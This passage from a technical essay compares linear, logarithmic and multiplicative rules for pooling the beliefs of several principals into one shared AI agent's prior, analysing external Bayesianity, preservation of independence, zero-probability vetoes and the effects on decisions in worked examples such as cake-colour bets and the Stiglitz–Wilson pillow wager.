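The result is still an average of the principals' updated probabilities, but with new weights. Each principal's old weight is multiplied by the probability they gave to the evidence, and the products are rescaled to sum to one. Alice gave "not white" a probability of 0.8 and Bob gave it 0.2, so their weights change from 0.5 each to 0.8 and 0.2. The pooled probability of red is then 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.70. Averaging after the update gives 0.625 because it uses the original weights of 0.5 each.

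The same formula updates the own-beliefs agent's priorities. That agent already forecasts with a linear pool, using its utility weights as belief weights, so a pooled agent that starts with the same weights and sees the same evidence always makes the same forecasts. But evidence also changes the own-beliefs agent's utility weights, while the pooled agent's stay fixed. In FrozenLake, eight successful moves would raise the belief weight of the principal who trusted the ice from 50% to about 86% in both agents. The own-beliefs agent would also give that principal's utility a weight of about 86%.

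A principal's influence over the agent's beliefs therefore still depends on predictive success, and a principal who gives zero probability to something that happens still permanently loses all influence. Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, argues that some such shift in influence is reasonable. In Yang's example, one expert gives a 90% chance to no disease outbreak and 10% to a mild one, while another is certain of a severe one. If both experts learn that there is an outbreak and their updated opinions are then averaged, a mild outbreak gets a probability of 1/2. This ignores evidence about the experts' reliability, since the first expert had thought any outbreak improbable. Pooling before updating takes that evidence into account and gives a mild outbreak a probability of only 1/11.

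Yang allows that the penalty might seem unfair if the decision-maker is acting on behalf of the two people rather than consulting them. This complaint has less force against a pooled agent than against an own-beliefs agent, because the first expert's interests still count as much as before. But the first expert can still complain, because they are now certain that the outbreak is mild and will watch an agent that works partly for them prepare for a severe one.

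Evans and Guo find another advantage of the reweighting. The news that the cake isn't white multiplies Alice's probability for red by 1.25 and Bob's by 5. It multiplies the pool's by 2, which is the average of 1.25 and 5 using the new weights. They prove that the pool's multiplier is always such an average when the principals agree on how likely the evidence is in each state. Evidence that makes every principal more confident of a state therefore makes the pool more confident of it.

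An agent that averaged its principals' current opinions after each observation, always with the original weights, would accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Before it learned anything about the cake, it would pay $70 for a ticket worth $100 if the cake is red, with a refund if it is white. After learning that the cake isn't white, it would average 0.75 and 0.5 and sell the ticket back for $62.50. It would therefore lose $7.50 if the cake isn't white and nothing if it is. Adding a $3.75 bet on "not white", at even odds that the agent considers fair, makes the loss $3.75 in both cases. Dietrich and List mention that someone could also sway the pooled opinion by choosing whether to release information before or after the pooling. The agent avoids the sure loss if it pools once, at the start, and only updates from then on, but whoever controls the timing of that pooling still has some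 power over the result.

The order of pooling and updating makes no difference if everyone gave the evidence the same probability, because the weights then don't change. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus in Motion*, illustrate this with three people who are all 70% sure that an ageing population is straining health care and pensions, but who disagree about whether the country needs new immigration policies. When they learn that it is, the pooled probability that the country needs the policies is two thirds in either order. Yang proves a converse for experts who share a utility function. If there are at least four states, and the rule respects the experts' unanimous preferences and never becomes less favourable to an option when all of them become more favourable to it, then only linear pools make the order irrelevant whenever the experts gave the evidence the same probability.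 External Bayesianity is the stronger property that the order never matters, whatever the evidence, and a linear pool has it only if one principal holds all the weight.

### Losing independence that everyone accepts

The shifting weights also explain the most common complaint about linear pools, which is that they can lose an independence judgment that all the principals share. Kyburg and Pittarelli consider a coin whose chance of heads may be anything from 0.1 to 0.5. Suppose Alice puts it at 0.1 and Bob at 0.5, and both are sure that the tosses are independent. Alice gives two heads in a row a probability of 0.01 and Bob 0.25, so with equal weights the pool gives it 0.13. But the pooled probability of heads on each toss is 0.3, so independence would require 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

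Alice and Bob both think that the first toss reveals nothing about the second, but the pooled agent disagrees. Bob considers a head on the first toss five times as likely as Alice does, so observing one raises the weight on his beliefs to 5/6 and the pooled probability of a second head from 0.3 to about 0.43.

With two principals, the gap between the pooled probability of both events and the product of their separate pooled probabilities is w₁w₂ times the difference in the principals' probabilities for one event times the difference for the other. For the coin, the gap is 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.04. Pennock and Wellman (2013) give an example with a smaller gap in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*. One agent gives each of two independent events a probability of 0.5, while another gives them 0.8 and 0.6, so the gap is 0.365 − 0.3575 = 0.0075. If the principals agree on the probability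 of either event, the gap is zero and the events remain independent under the pooled probabilities, as Evans and Guo also note.

Kyburg and Pittarelli show how someone could profit from the pooled odds on the coin. An opponent sells the agent a ticket for $13 that pays $100 on two heads, and buys from it for $25.50 a ticket that pays $150 on a head followed by a tail. Both prices are fair by the pooled probabilities. If Alice or Bob is exactly right, so that the coin's true chance of heads is 0.1 or 0.5, the opponent breaks even on average. If the chance is anywhere in between, the opponent profits on average, by as much as $10 per pair of tosses when it is 0.3. Updating on the tosses would only move the agent's odds towards whichever of 0.1 and 0.5 was closer to the true chance, since a mixture of the two never settles on 0.3.

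How much this counts against the linear pool is debatable. Pennock and Wellman cite a 1987 theorem by Genest and Wagner which implies that, with five or more states, no rule of the usual kinds can preserve every independence that people agree on unless it copies one person's probabilities. Dietrich and List doubt that a rule should preserve them all. They think there is good reason to preserve only independence with a basis in causal structure, since two events may be independent in everyone's probabilities by numerical accident. The independence of the coin tosses clearly has such a basis.

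The loss also makes computation harder. Pennock and Wellman study Bayesian networks, diagrams that store a large probability distribution compactly by recording which events depend directly on which others. When pooling creates new dependences, the combined network needs extra links and may no longer be compact. An agent can avoid most of this problem by storing each principal's network separately, along with the current belief weights, and averaging the networks' probabilities with those weights whenever it needs one.

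## Multiplying the principals' probabilities

A pooled agent can also multiply its principals' probabilities instead of adding them. The logarithmic pool, which many authors call the geometric pool, gives a state s the probability

p(s) = p₁(s)^w₁ × p₂(s)^w₂ × … × pₙ(s)^wₙ / Z,

where no belief weight is negative, the weights sum to one, and Z is the total of the numerators over all the states. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to one. With two principals and equal weights, each numerator is the square root of the product of their probabilities. For the cake that may be red, green or white, the numerators are √0.06 ≈ 0.245, √0.02 ≈ 0.141 and √0.16 = 0.400, which total 0.786.

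| | Red | Green | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bob | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Linear pool | 0.350 | 0.150 | 0.500 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.311 | 0.180 | 0.509 |

The two pools are close here, but they can be far apart when somebody is nearly certain. This is easiest to see for a yes-or-no question, where the logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the principals' odds:

ln[p/(1 − p)] = w₁ ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)] + … + wₙ ln[pₙ/(1 − pₙ)].

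Suppose Alice is 99% sure of something and Bob is 50% sure. Her odds are 99 to 1 and his are 1 to 1, so with equal weights the logarithmic pool gives odds of √99, or about 9.95, to 1. That is a probability of 91%, compared with 74.5% under the linear pool. If Alice becomes 99.9% sure, the linear pool rises by less than half a percentage point, but the logarithmic pool rises to 97%. When the principals are equally confident in opposite directions, as in the original case where Alice is 90% sure of red and Bob is 90% sure of green, both pools give 50%. Changing the rule therefore doesn't answer the complaint that Alice and Bob both think 50% is badly wrong.

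### The closest distribution

One argument for the logarithmic pool is that no other distribution is as close to everyone's beliefs. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(q‖p) = Σₛ q(s) ln[q(s)/p(s)].

This is the extra log loss that someone with probabilities q expects from forecasting with p instead. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Balsubramani (2026), in *Information from coincidences*, states that the logarithmic pool is the only distribution q that minimizes w₁D(q‖p₁) + … + wₙD(q‖pₙ). The proof is short. Because the weights sum to one, that weighted sum equals

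Σₛ q(s) ln[q(s) / (p₁(s)^w₁ × … × pₙ(s)^wₙ)] = D(q‖p) − ln Z,

where p is the logarithmic pool. Z doesn't depend on q, so the sum is smallest when D(q‖p) is zero, which means that q is the pool itself. For Alice and Bob the minimum is −ln 0.786 ≈ 0.240. The linear pool scores 0.245.

However, the divergence depends on the order of its arguments. Razo and Cohen (2026), in *Dual Boundary Condition Inference*, note that minimizing the weighted sum of D(pᵢ‖q) instead gives the linear pool. Here D(pᵢ‖q) measures how much accuracy principal i expects, by their own probabilities, to lose by accepting the compromise. A designer who wants the principals to expect good forecasts from the agent therefore has more reason to choose the linear pool, and the argument from closeness does little to settle which pool to use.

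### Evidence before or after pooling

The case for the logarithmic pool is stronger when evidence arrives, because pooling before or after updating gives the same result. Suppose the agent learns that the cake isn't white. If it has already pooled the probabilities, red gets 0.311/(0.311 + 0.180) ≈ 0.634. If Alice and Bob update first, their probabilities for red are 0.75 and 0.5. The numerators are then √0.375 ≈ 0.612 for red and √0.125 ≈ 0.354 for green, and red again gets 0.634. The linear pool gave 0.70 when pooling came first and 0.625 when updating came first.

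A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if, when everyone updates on the same evidence, updating before pooling gives the same result as updating after. Genest, McConway and Schervish (1986), in *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, credit the term to Madansky (1964). Madansky's RAND memo, *Externally Bayesian Groups*, introduces the axiom that a group's decisions should look to an outsider like those of a Bayesian.

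The general definition has to cover evidence that makes some states less likely without excluding them. A likelihood function L describes such evidence by giving, for each state s, the probability L(s) of getting it if s is the true state. Updating multiplies each p(s) by L(s) and rescales the results to sum to one. "Not white" is the special case where L is 1 for red and green and 0 for white.

Dietrich and List prove in a few lines that the logarithmic pool is externally Bayesian. After the update, principal i's probability for s is proportional to pᵢ(s)L(s). Pooling the updated probabilities gives s a probability proportional to

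[p₁(s)L(s)]^w₁ × … × [pₙ(s)L(s)]^wₙ = p₁(s)^w₁ × … × pₙ(s)^wₙ × L(s)^(w₁ + … + wₙ).

The weights sum to one, so the last factor is L(s), and the expression is the old pool's numerator times L(s). Updating the old pool gives a distribution proportional to the same product. Both distributions sum to one, so they are equal.

Suppose a sensor shows "warm" with probability 0.8 for a red cake, 0.4 for a green one and 0.1 for a white one, and everyone accepts these figures. After a "warm" reading, Alice's probability for red is 0.83 and Bob's is 0.40. The pooled probability is 0.67 whether they pool before or after updating on the reading.

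People also change their minds after a glimpse in poor light, without being able to say exactly what they learned. Wagner (2010), in *Jeffrey conditioning and external Bayesianity*, shows that externally Bayesian rules are exactly those for which the order of updating and pooling doesn't matter with this vaguer evidence either, provided the evidence is specified by how much it multiplies people's odds. A glimpse that doubles everyone's odds of red against green meets that condition. A glimpse after which everyone gives "red or green" a probability of 70% doesn't, because Alice started at 80% and Bob at 20%, so it multiplied their odds by different amounts. Updating first would then give "red or green" a pooled probability of 69.3%, while pooling first would give 70%.

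### Fixed weights

The logarithmic pool achieves this by keeping its belief weights fixed, whereas a linear pool shifts weight towards whoever gave the evidence a higher probability. For example, Bob keeps half of the weight in a logarithmic pool after the agent learns that the cake isn't white, even though he gave that only a 20% chance.

The difference matters most over a long run of evidence. Take the coin that Alice thinks lands heads 10% of the time and Bob thinks is fair, where both are sure that the tosses are independent. The logarithmic pool gives heads odds of √(1/9 × 1), or 1 to 3, which is 25%. The pooled probability of two heads in a row is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625, so the tosses remain independent. But the agent will still put heads at 25% after a thousand tosses of which half were heads, whereas a linear pool would have moved nearly all of its weight to Bob. Alice wouldn't have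 learned anything from the tosses either. If she and Bob each gave some probability to other biases, the tosses would change their beliefs, and the pool would change too.

Pennock and Wellman show that if everyone agrees that two events are independent, and the model contains no other events, the logarithmic pool always preserves that independence. In their earlier example of two independent events, it gives the two a joint probability of 0.367, the product of their separate pooled probabilities. In larger models, it preserves the independences in a Markov network, an undirected diagram in which each event is independent of all the others given its neighbours. If everyone's distribution is a product of factors that each involve only linked events, multiplying the distributions gives another product of such factors.

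### Other rules with the same property

Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved a converse. If the members share a likelihood for the data, then "under certain regularity conditions" the logarithmic pool, with weights that are non-negative and sum to one, is the only externally Bayesian rule. Roche (2019), in *Composite Bayesian inference*, describes the main condition as requiring that the pooled probability of an outcome depend only on the principals' probabilities for that same outcome. (This has to mean the probability before rescaling, since rescaling brings in all the other outcomes.)

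Without such a condition, other rules qualify. Genest and his coauthors characterized all of them in 1986. Dietrich and List explain that these rules can differ from the ordinary logarithmic pool by letting the weights depend on what the principals believe, as long as shared evidence can't change the weights. For instance, a rule could give Alice 70% of the weight whenever her odds of red against green are more than twice Bob's, and 50% otherwise. Shared evidence multiplies both people's odds by the same factor, so the ratio of their odds stays the same and so do the weights. Dietrich and List consider the extra axioms that exclude such rules technical and not very compelling in themselves.

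In *A theory of Bayesian groups*, Dietrich gets uniqueness from different conditions. There must be at least three states, including one that nobody rules out. If every principal assigns equal probability to every state, the pool must do so too, and the pool must vary continuously with the principals' beliefs. Most importantly, the rule must handle evidence that excludes states. The older theorems considered only evidence with a positive likelihood in every state, and Dietrich points out that uniqueness fails under that restriction because the weights can vary.

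### Disagreement about what an observation means

External Bayesianity applies only when the principals agree on what the evidence means. This is a serious limitation in Critch's model of a shared agent, where the principals may disagree about how the agent's sensors work.

Suppose Alice and Bob both think a cake is equally likely to be red or green. The robot has a light that may come on when the robot sees the cake. They agree that the light comes on half the time for a red cake, but Alice thinks it comes on 90% of the time for a green cake and Bob thinks 10%. They therefore have no common likelihood L with which to update a pooled belief about the colour.

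The agent can avoid this by pooling over finer states that specify both the colour and what the light does. The observation is then an event that excludes some of the states, and Dietrich calls such an observation "representable".

| Colour and light | Alice | Bob | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, on | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 |
| Red, off | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 |
| Green, on | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.1875 |
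| Green, off | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.1875 |

This restores the property. Pooling first and then updating on the light coming on gives red a probability of 0.3125/0.5 = 62.5%. Updating first puts Alice at 36% and Bob at 83%, and their pool is also 62.5%.

However, the pooled probability of red was already 62.5% before anyone looked at the light, though Alice and Bob both put it at 50%. Pooling lowered the probability of green because they disagree about how the light responds to green cakes. Looking at the light doesn't correct this, because the pooled probability of red is 62.5% whether the light comes on or stays off.

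An agent that pooled over colours alone would start at 50%. To match the result of pooling Alice and Bob's updated beliefs, it would have to use the geometric average of their likelihoods. For a green cake, this is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3 for "on" and also 0.3 for "off". These add up to only 0.6, so the agent would be reasoning as though a green cake had a 40% chance of leaving the light neither on nor off. It would then count either reading as evidence for red.

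Pennock and Wellman find the same effect in Bayesian networks. If all the principals agree that two events are independent, but a third event depends on both, the logarithmic pool generally makes the first two dependent. For example, everyone may agree that two faults in a machine occur independently and that either can set off an alarm. If they disagree about how the alarm responds to particular combinations of faults, the pool makes those combinations less likely, so the faults are no longer independent.

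### Veto by zero

Since the pool multiplies probabilities, if any principal with positive weight assigns zero probability to a possibility, the pooled probability is zero too. If Carol has 1% of the weight and is certain that the cake isn't red, the agent is also certain, whatever Alice and Bob think. No later evidence can change this, because updating multiplies zero by the likelihood.

This can easily happen by accident. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, interviewed eight experts to build a prior for the flow of steel through the US economy in 2012. They recommend asking experts, where possible, how likely a quantity is to fall within each of several fixed intervals. If one expert leaves an interval empty, a logarithmic pool excludes that interval for everybody. Dong and colleagues contrast this with the linear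 pool, which keeps any value that at least one expert finds plausible.

In a linear pool, a principal who rules out an event loses all influence over the agent's beliefs if that event happens. A logarithmic pool gives the event zero probability whatever the other principals believe, so the agent has no way to update if it happens. In FrozenLake, for example, Principal 1 believed that every move succeeds. An agent using a logarithmic pool would have been certain of this too, and after the first slip it would have had no possible histories to consider.

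If every state gets probability zero from at least one principal, there is no pool. This happens in Yang's disease outbreak example, where one expert is certain of a severe outbreak and the other is certain there won't be one. Dietrich proves that a rule that always gives an answer, even in such cases, can meet the conditions for uniqueness only by copying one person's beliefs. Dietrich and List avoid such cases by requiring every principal to give every state a positive probability.

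That requirement prevents a complete veto, but very small probabilities still have a lot of influence. If Alice gives red a probability of 90% and Bob gives it one in a million, a logarithmic pool with equal weights gives red about 0.3%, compared with 45% for a linear pool.

### Dependence on grouping

The logarithmic pool's result also depends on which states the agent distinguishes. With three colours, the pool gives "red or green" a probability of 0.311 + 0.180 ≈ 0.491. If the agent merges red and green into "coloured" before pooling, Alice gives this state 0.8 and Bob gives it 0.2. The numerators for "coloured" and "white" are then both √0.16 = 0.4, so "coloured" gets 0.5.

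The gap comes from disagreement within the merged state. If the cake is coloured, Alice thinks red is three times as likely as green, while Bob thinks they are equally likely. If they had agreed about this, splitting the state would have made no difference. When they disagree, Hölder's inequality implies that the numerators of the parts always add up to less than the numerator of the whole, here 0.386 instead of 0.4. Splitting a state by details the principals disagree about therefore lowers its pooled probability, if the other states stay the same.

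This effect can be large. Suppose Alice gives red, green and white probabilities of 0.89, 0.01 and 0.10, and Bob gives them 0.01, 0.89 and 0.10. Both are 90% sure that the cake is coloured. The numerators are 0.094 for red, 0.094 for green and 0.100 for white, so the pool gives white 35%. If Alice ruled out green and Bob ruled out red, the agent would be certain that the cake was white. An engineer who splits one state into five for convenience may therefore change the agent's belief about something on which all its principals agree.

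Pennock and Wellman report a theorem of Genest's that no rule can give the same answer for any grouping, be externally Bayesian and preserve unanimous opinions, unless it always copies the same principal. This follows from two earlier results. With three or more states, only linear pools preserve unanimity and give the same answer for any grouping, and linear pools are externally Bayesian only if one principal has all the weight.

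The theorem doesn't apply to a single yes-or-no question, because with only two states there is nothing to merge. In that case the logarithmic pool has all these properties. With three or more states, designers must choose between the properties. If they choose external Bayesianity, they should decide which states matter before they know what the principals believe. Otherwise they could make an outcome look less likely by splitting it into cases whose relative likelihood the principals disagree about.

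### Shared and private evidence

Dietrich and List qualify the case for the logarithmic pool. They think it reasonable to require that the pool preserve unanimous opinions and be externally Bayesian when people interpret the same evidence differently, but neither requirement is convincing when each person has evidence of their own. In that case the logarithmic pool has the same fault as the linear pool. If separate evidence has raised each of several climate experts' probabilities to 90%, the pooled probability stays at 90% rather than rising further.

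For private evidence, they recommend multiplicative pooling, which gives each principal an exponent of one:

p(s) is proportional to p₀(s) × p₁(s) × … × pₙ(s).

The extra factor p₀ is a fixed distribution that accounts for background information the principals share. Dietrich and List derive this rule from a requirement they call individualwise Bayesianity, which says that the pooled result must be the same whether one person learns something before the pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards. Multiplicative pooling meets this requirement because the likelihood L enters the product once either way.

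To prove that no other rule meets the requirement, suppose everyone starts by spreading their belief evenly over the states, and let p₀ be the pool the rule returns. If the first principal then learns something whose likelihood in each state s is p₁(s), their belief changes from the even spread to p₁. By the requirement, the pool must change by the same factor, to p₀ × p₁. Repeating this for the other principals gives the formula.

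The factor p₀ is needed because the principals may all have started from the same probability. Suppose two people both start at 20% for some claim, and each finds separate evidence that raises it to 50%. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by four, so together they raise the odds from 1:4 to 4:1, or 80%. Multiplying the two people's final odds of 1:1 gives only 50%, because it counts the low starting point twice. Tammet and colleagues correct for this by dividing the product by the starting odds once, which gives 80%.

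Razo and Cohen explain the difference between the two rules by how many times each piece of evidence is counted. With two principals, shared evidence enters the product twice, so each copy needs an exponent of one half, while private evidence enters once and should count in full. Multiplicative pooling therefore goes wrong if Alice and Bob both update on the earlier "warm" sensor reading before their probabilities are pooled. With an even p₀, the rule then counts the reading twice and gives red a probability of 89%, whereas pooling first and then updating gives 67%.

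The sensor reading causes this problem because it doesn't exclude any states. Dietrich shows that when everyone learns that some state is impossible, any exponents work as long as at least one is positive. Multiplicative pooling gives red a probability of 75% whether the principals learn that the cake isn't white before or after pooling. For evidence described by a likelihood function, the exponents must sum to one if the evidence is shared and must each equal one if it is private. No rule can handle both kinds of likelihood evidence, because the final probabilities don't show which evidence the principals share.

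Tammet and colleagues use an example from Pettigrew and Weisberg in which an AI model fails 12 of 20 tasks in one test and 18 of 20 in another. Each tester starts from a flat prior and forms a distribution over the true failure rate. The logarithmic pool of the two distributions is what someone would believe after seeing 15 failures in 20 tasks, while the multiplicative pool is what they would believe after seeing 30 in 40. Both put the failure rate at around 75%, but the multiplicative pool is narrower, and the extra confidence is justified only if the two tests used different tasks.

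For many simple decisions, the choice of rule makes no difference. Tammet and colleagues prove that for a yes-or-no question, the equal-weight linear pool, the equal-weight logarithmic pool and multiplicative pooling with an even p₀ always fall on the same side of 50%. The choice can matter when the threshold for acting isn't 50%. Reports of 30% and 80% give 55%, 57% and 63% respectively, so an agent that acts only above 60% would act only under multiplicative pooling.

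The exponent can also reverse a choice between groups of outcomes. In an example from Razo and Cohen, the products of two people's probabilities for four outcomes are in the proportions 0.9, 0.01, 0.3 and 0.3. Suppose one option succeeds in the first two outcomes and another in the last two. Under multiplicative pooling, the first option has the higher total, 0.91 against 0.60. The logarithmic pool takes the square root of each product before adding, which gives the second option the higher total, 1.095 against 1.049.

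Critch and Russell assume that the principals have already heard each other out, but this doesn't settle which rule fits. If the principals have also shared their reasons, their remaining disagreement is about the same evidence, and the logarithmic pool fits better. If they have only stated their conclusions, some of their evidence may still be private.

### Whether an agent needs to be externally Bayesian

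Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak argued in *Groupthink* (2015) that a group's beliefs should follow Bayes' rule whenever all its members learn something. According to Dietrich, they support this with a Dutch book argument that a group breaking the rule will accept a sure loss, like the agent that averaged its principals' opinions again after each observation. They prove as their main theorem that, under some further conditions, only weighted geometric rules meet this requirement. Dietrich calls failing it "a death penalty for the averaging rule", and accepts their general conclusion while correcting the details.

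The argument assumes that the group keeps re-forming its beliefs by pooling what its members currently think. That may be true of a committee, but a shared agent that pools once and then only updates avoids the sure loss whichever pooling method it uses. The argument therefore doesn't rule out using an average as a pooled agent's prior.

The statistician Dennis Lindley objected to the requirement because a group need not behave like one person. He is associated with the alternative supra-Bayesian approach, in which one decision-maker treats everybody's stated probabilities as evidence and updates on them. This decision-maker could reasonably care whether people state their probabilities before or after updating on the evidence. Yang treats how well people predicted the evidence as a sign of their reliability, and the decision-maker can no longer tell this from their updated probabilities.

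Lindley's objection has less force for a shared agent than for a group, since the agent has to act as one decision-maker. But acting as one decision-maker requires only a single prior and consistent updating. The objection still seems right that the principals' later opinions, if pooled again, need not match the agent's updated beliefs.

The supra-Bayesian alternative, though, requires the decision-maker to have a prior over the states and a view of how likely each combination of reports would be in each state, as Pennock and Wellman explain. Dietrich adds that the result is the belief of an outside planner, not of the group. For an agent that serves Alice and Bob, someone would have to supply the planner's prior, and there may be nobody they would both trust to do it.

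In *Support for Geometric Pooling*, Baccelli and Stewart (2020) partly reconcile the two approaches. They show that geometric pooling can give the same answer as supra-Bayesian updating if everyone starts from a common prior, while under standard assumptions linear pooling can do so only in trivial cases. This is an advantage for geometric pooling, but Baccelli and Stewart call their conditions restrictive. Their result also offers little support when the principals' priors differ, which is when pooling is most needed.

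External Bayesianity is more useful when people may pool the same beliefs at different times. Suppose a company deploys two copies of an agent for Alice and Bob. It pools their beliefs for the first copy before a public announcement that the cake isn't white, and for the second copy afterwards. With linear pools, the first copy gives red 70% and the second gives it 62.5%. An outsider could buy a $100 ticket on red from the second copy for $62.50, sell it to the first for $70, and keep the difference at Alice and Bob's expense. With logarithmic pools, both copies would give red 63.4%, provided they distinguish the same states.

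## How one combined prior changes the agent's decisions

Whichever pool a designer picks, the agent ends up with one prior and applies it to everyone's utility. With a linear pool, it is easy to see what this does to the agent's objective. An expectation under an average of several distributions is the average of the separate expectations, so E_p[Σᵢ vᵢUᵢ] becomes

Σᵢ Σⱼ vᵢwⱼ Eⱼ[Uᵢ].

Eⱼ[Uᵢ] is the utility that principal j expects principal i to get. With two principals there are four such terms, two of which estimate one principal's utility using the other's beliefs. The own-beliefs agent keeps only the terms where i equals j, without the belief weights.

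The four expectations for two policies in the two-colour cake case are:

| Policy | Alice's utility, Alice's beliefs | Alice's utility, Bob's beliefs | Bob's utility, Alice's beliefs | Bob's utility, Bob's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 27 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Half each | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

With equal belief weights and equal utility weights, the own-beliefs agent averages the first and last columns, which gives 27 for the winner-takes-all policy and 20 for the even split, so it chooses winner-takes-all. The pooled agent averages all four columns, which gives 15 and 20, so it chooses the even split. The decisions differ because the pooled agent also counts Alice's forecast that Bob will probably get no cake under winner-takes-all, and Bob's matching forecast about Alice.

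In general, the pooled agent's value for an option differs from the own-beliefs agent's by

Σᵢ vᵢ Σⱼ wⱼ(Eⱼ[Uᵢ] − Eᵢ[Uᵢ]).

An option therefore loses value if each principal expects to do better from it than the others expect that principal to do. The value of the winner-takes-all policy falls by 12.

If the principals all have the same utility function and each one's belief weight equals their utility weight, the two agents always agree, because both objectives reduce to Σⱼ vⱼEⱼ[U]. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) describes a reform with two possible outcomes, depending on events such as international affairs. Suppose the reform gives each of two politicians a utility of 30 in one state of the world and −70 in the other. If one politician assigns the good state a probability of 80% and the other assigns it 30%, their expected utilities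 are 10 and −40. With equal weights, both agents value the reform at −15 and reject it.

Kurata and Nakamura also consider opposed interests, where the reform gives one politician 30 and the other −70, and the state determines which. If each is 80% sure that the state favors them, the reform is like the duel. Each expects to gain 10, so the own-beliefs agent adopts it. The pooled agent rejects it because the two utilities add up to −40 in either state.

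### Why the pooled agent shares the cake

Similarly, in the cake case, a pooled agent with equal utility weights splits the cake whatever its colour, because half a cake each gives a total utility of 40, while a whole cake for one person gives 30. Alice and Bob each expect 20 from the split, compared with 27 from the bet.

The agent splits the cake because the utility weights stay equal after it has seen the colour, which prevents the bet. The pooled prior plays no part in this result. The agent would split the cake whether it gave red a 1%, 50% or 90% chance, and it knows the colour by the time it acts. With equal weights, Critch and Russell's fixed-weight agent also splits the cake, without any pooling.

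But fixed weights don't guarantee sharing. If Alice has 70% of the utility weight, which is above the two-thirds threshold, the pooled agent gives her every cake. The own-beliefs agent with the same starting weights would still give Bob a green cake, so pooling reduces his expected utility from 27 to zero.

Pooling matters when the agent can commit itself before it sees the evidence. An agent with fixed, equal utility weights that uses each principal's own beliefs prefers the winner-takes-all policy before the cake arrives, so it would give something up to lock itself into the bet. Once it has seen the cake, it would rather share. An agent that pools the beliefs first prefers sharing at both times.

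Some bets also require a costly action before anyone knows who is right. *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) retells a story about the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson, who disagreed about the filling of a pillow. Stiglitz was 90% sure that it was natural, and Wilson was 90% sure that it wasn't. They agreed that the loser would pay the winner $100. They could settle the bet only by cutting the pillow open, and the winner would then replace it for $50. Each man expected to gain $35, so an agent that judged each man's gain by his own beliefs would cut the pillow, even if it never changed their utility weights. Under any single prior, the $100 payment cancels out and the two men together lose $50 for certain, so an agent that used one prior for both men would leave the pillow intact, whichever prior it used.

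By Stiglitz's beliefs, the bet gains him $35 on average and costs Wilson $85. An agent that adopted those beliefs would prefer the bet to doing nothing only if it gave Stiglitz more than about 71% of the utility weight. But Brunnermeier and colleagues point out that, by those same beliefs, both men would do better if Wilson gave Stiglitz $80 and they left the pillow intact. For every mixture of the two men's beliefs, the researchers find a payment that leaves both better off than the bet would, so a pooled agent that can move money directly has no reason to cut the pillow.

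The choice of prior affects the agent's decision when the total payoff depends on the facts. In a variant of the story, Wilson is 90% sure that the pillow is poisonous, and discovering this would bring him a further benefit of $100. Cutting the pillow open loses $50 in total if it is harmless and gains $100 if it is poisonous, since nobody has to replace a poisonous pillow. With equal belief weights, the agent puts the chance of poison at 50% and cuts the pillow, for an expected gain of $25. With three quarters of the belief weight on Stiglitz, it puts the chance at 30% and leaves the pillow alone.

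An agent that pools beliefs can still approve a deal between people who disagree, as long as the deal doesn't depend on their disagreement. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, imagine a computer scientist, Agnes, whose start-up will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose the initial $1 million if it fails. She is 90% sure of success but can't bear the risk. Barry, an investor, thinks the chance is only 30%, but is willing to put up the money for half the profit. Even at 30%, the two together gain $2.3 million on average, so an agent that adds up their money would approve the deal however it weighted their beliefs.

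### A treatment that affects only Alice

In a bet, one principal's gain is another's loss, so refusing it is fairly easy to defend. But the same cross-terms also appear in decisions where no one gains at another's expense.

Suppose the agent can give Alice a treatment that has no effect on Bob. She gains 10 if it works and loses 6 whether it works or not. Alice thinks it has a 90% chance of working, so she expects a gain of 0.9 × 10 − 6 = 3. Bob thinks the chance is 10%, so he expects her to lose 5. The own-beliefs agent values the treatment at 3v₁ and provides it. With equal belief weights, the pooled agent puts the chance of success at 50%, values the treatment at (0.5 × 10 − 6)v₁ = −v₁, and does not provide it. It would do the same with a logarithmic pool, which also gives 50%.

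Alice wants the treatment and Bob is indifferent. If the treatment also saved Bob an errand worth 0.1 to him, both would prefer it. With equal utility weights, the pooled agent would still refuse, which violates the ex ante Pareto principle.

Giving Alice more utility weight doesn't help, because it only multiplies a negative number. She needs more than 62.5% of the belief weight to raise the pooled probability above 60%, where the treatment becomes worthwhile. Her position gets worse as the group grows. If the agent serves ten people with equal belief weights and the other nine agree with Bob, the pooled probability is 18% and the agent expects a loss of 4.2 from the treatment, even though it still affects only Alice.

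Bob may be right, in which case the refusal spares Alice a bad treatment. But the agent acts on a probability of 50%, which neither of them holds. Mudekereza (2025), in *Robust Social Planning*, studies a planner who worries that everyone's beliefs may be distorted, and finds that under certain conditions such a planner adopts one individual's beliefs instead of a blend. The reasoning is that a blend is a statistical artefact with less knowledge behind it than the individual beliefs that went into it. This approach would avoid the 50% figure, but one person's beliefs would then determine decisions for everyone, and if the planner chose Bob's, Alice would still go without her treatment.

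Brunnermeier and colleagues are more cautious about private decisions. They call one outcome better than another only if it has the higher total utility under every mixture of the people's beliefs. This criterion rules out the pillow bet, but not a person's decision to invest much of her wealth in one company's stock, which may look unwise to an observer but makes sense given her own beliefs. Alice's treatment is similar, since the mixtures run from 10% to 90% and the treatment is worthwhile only above 60%. When the criterion gives no verdict, they advise the planner not to intervene. An agent that controls the treatment can't stay out of it so easily, though it could take the lack of a verdict as a reason to do what Alice asks.

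### Pooling only shared stakes

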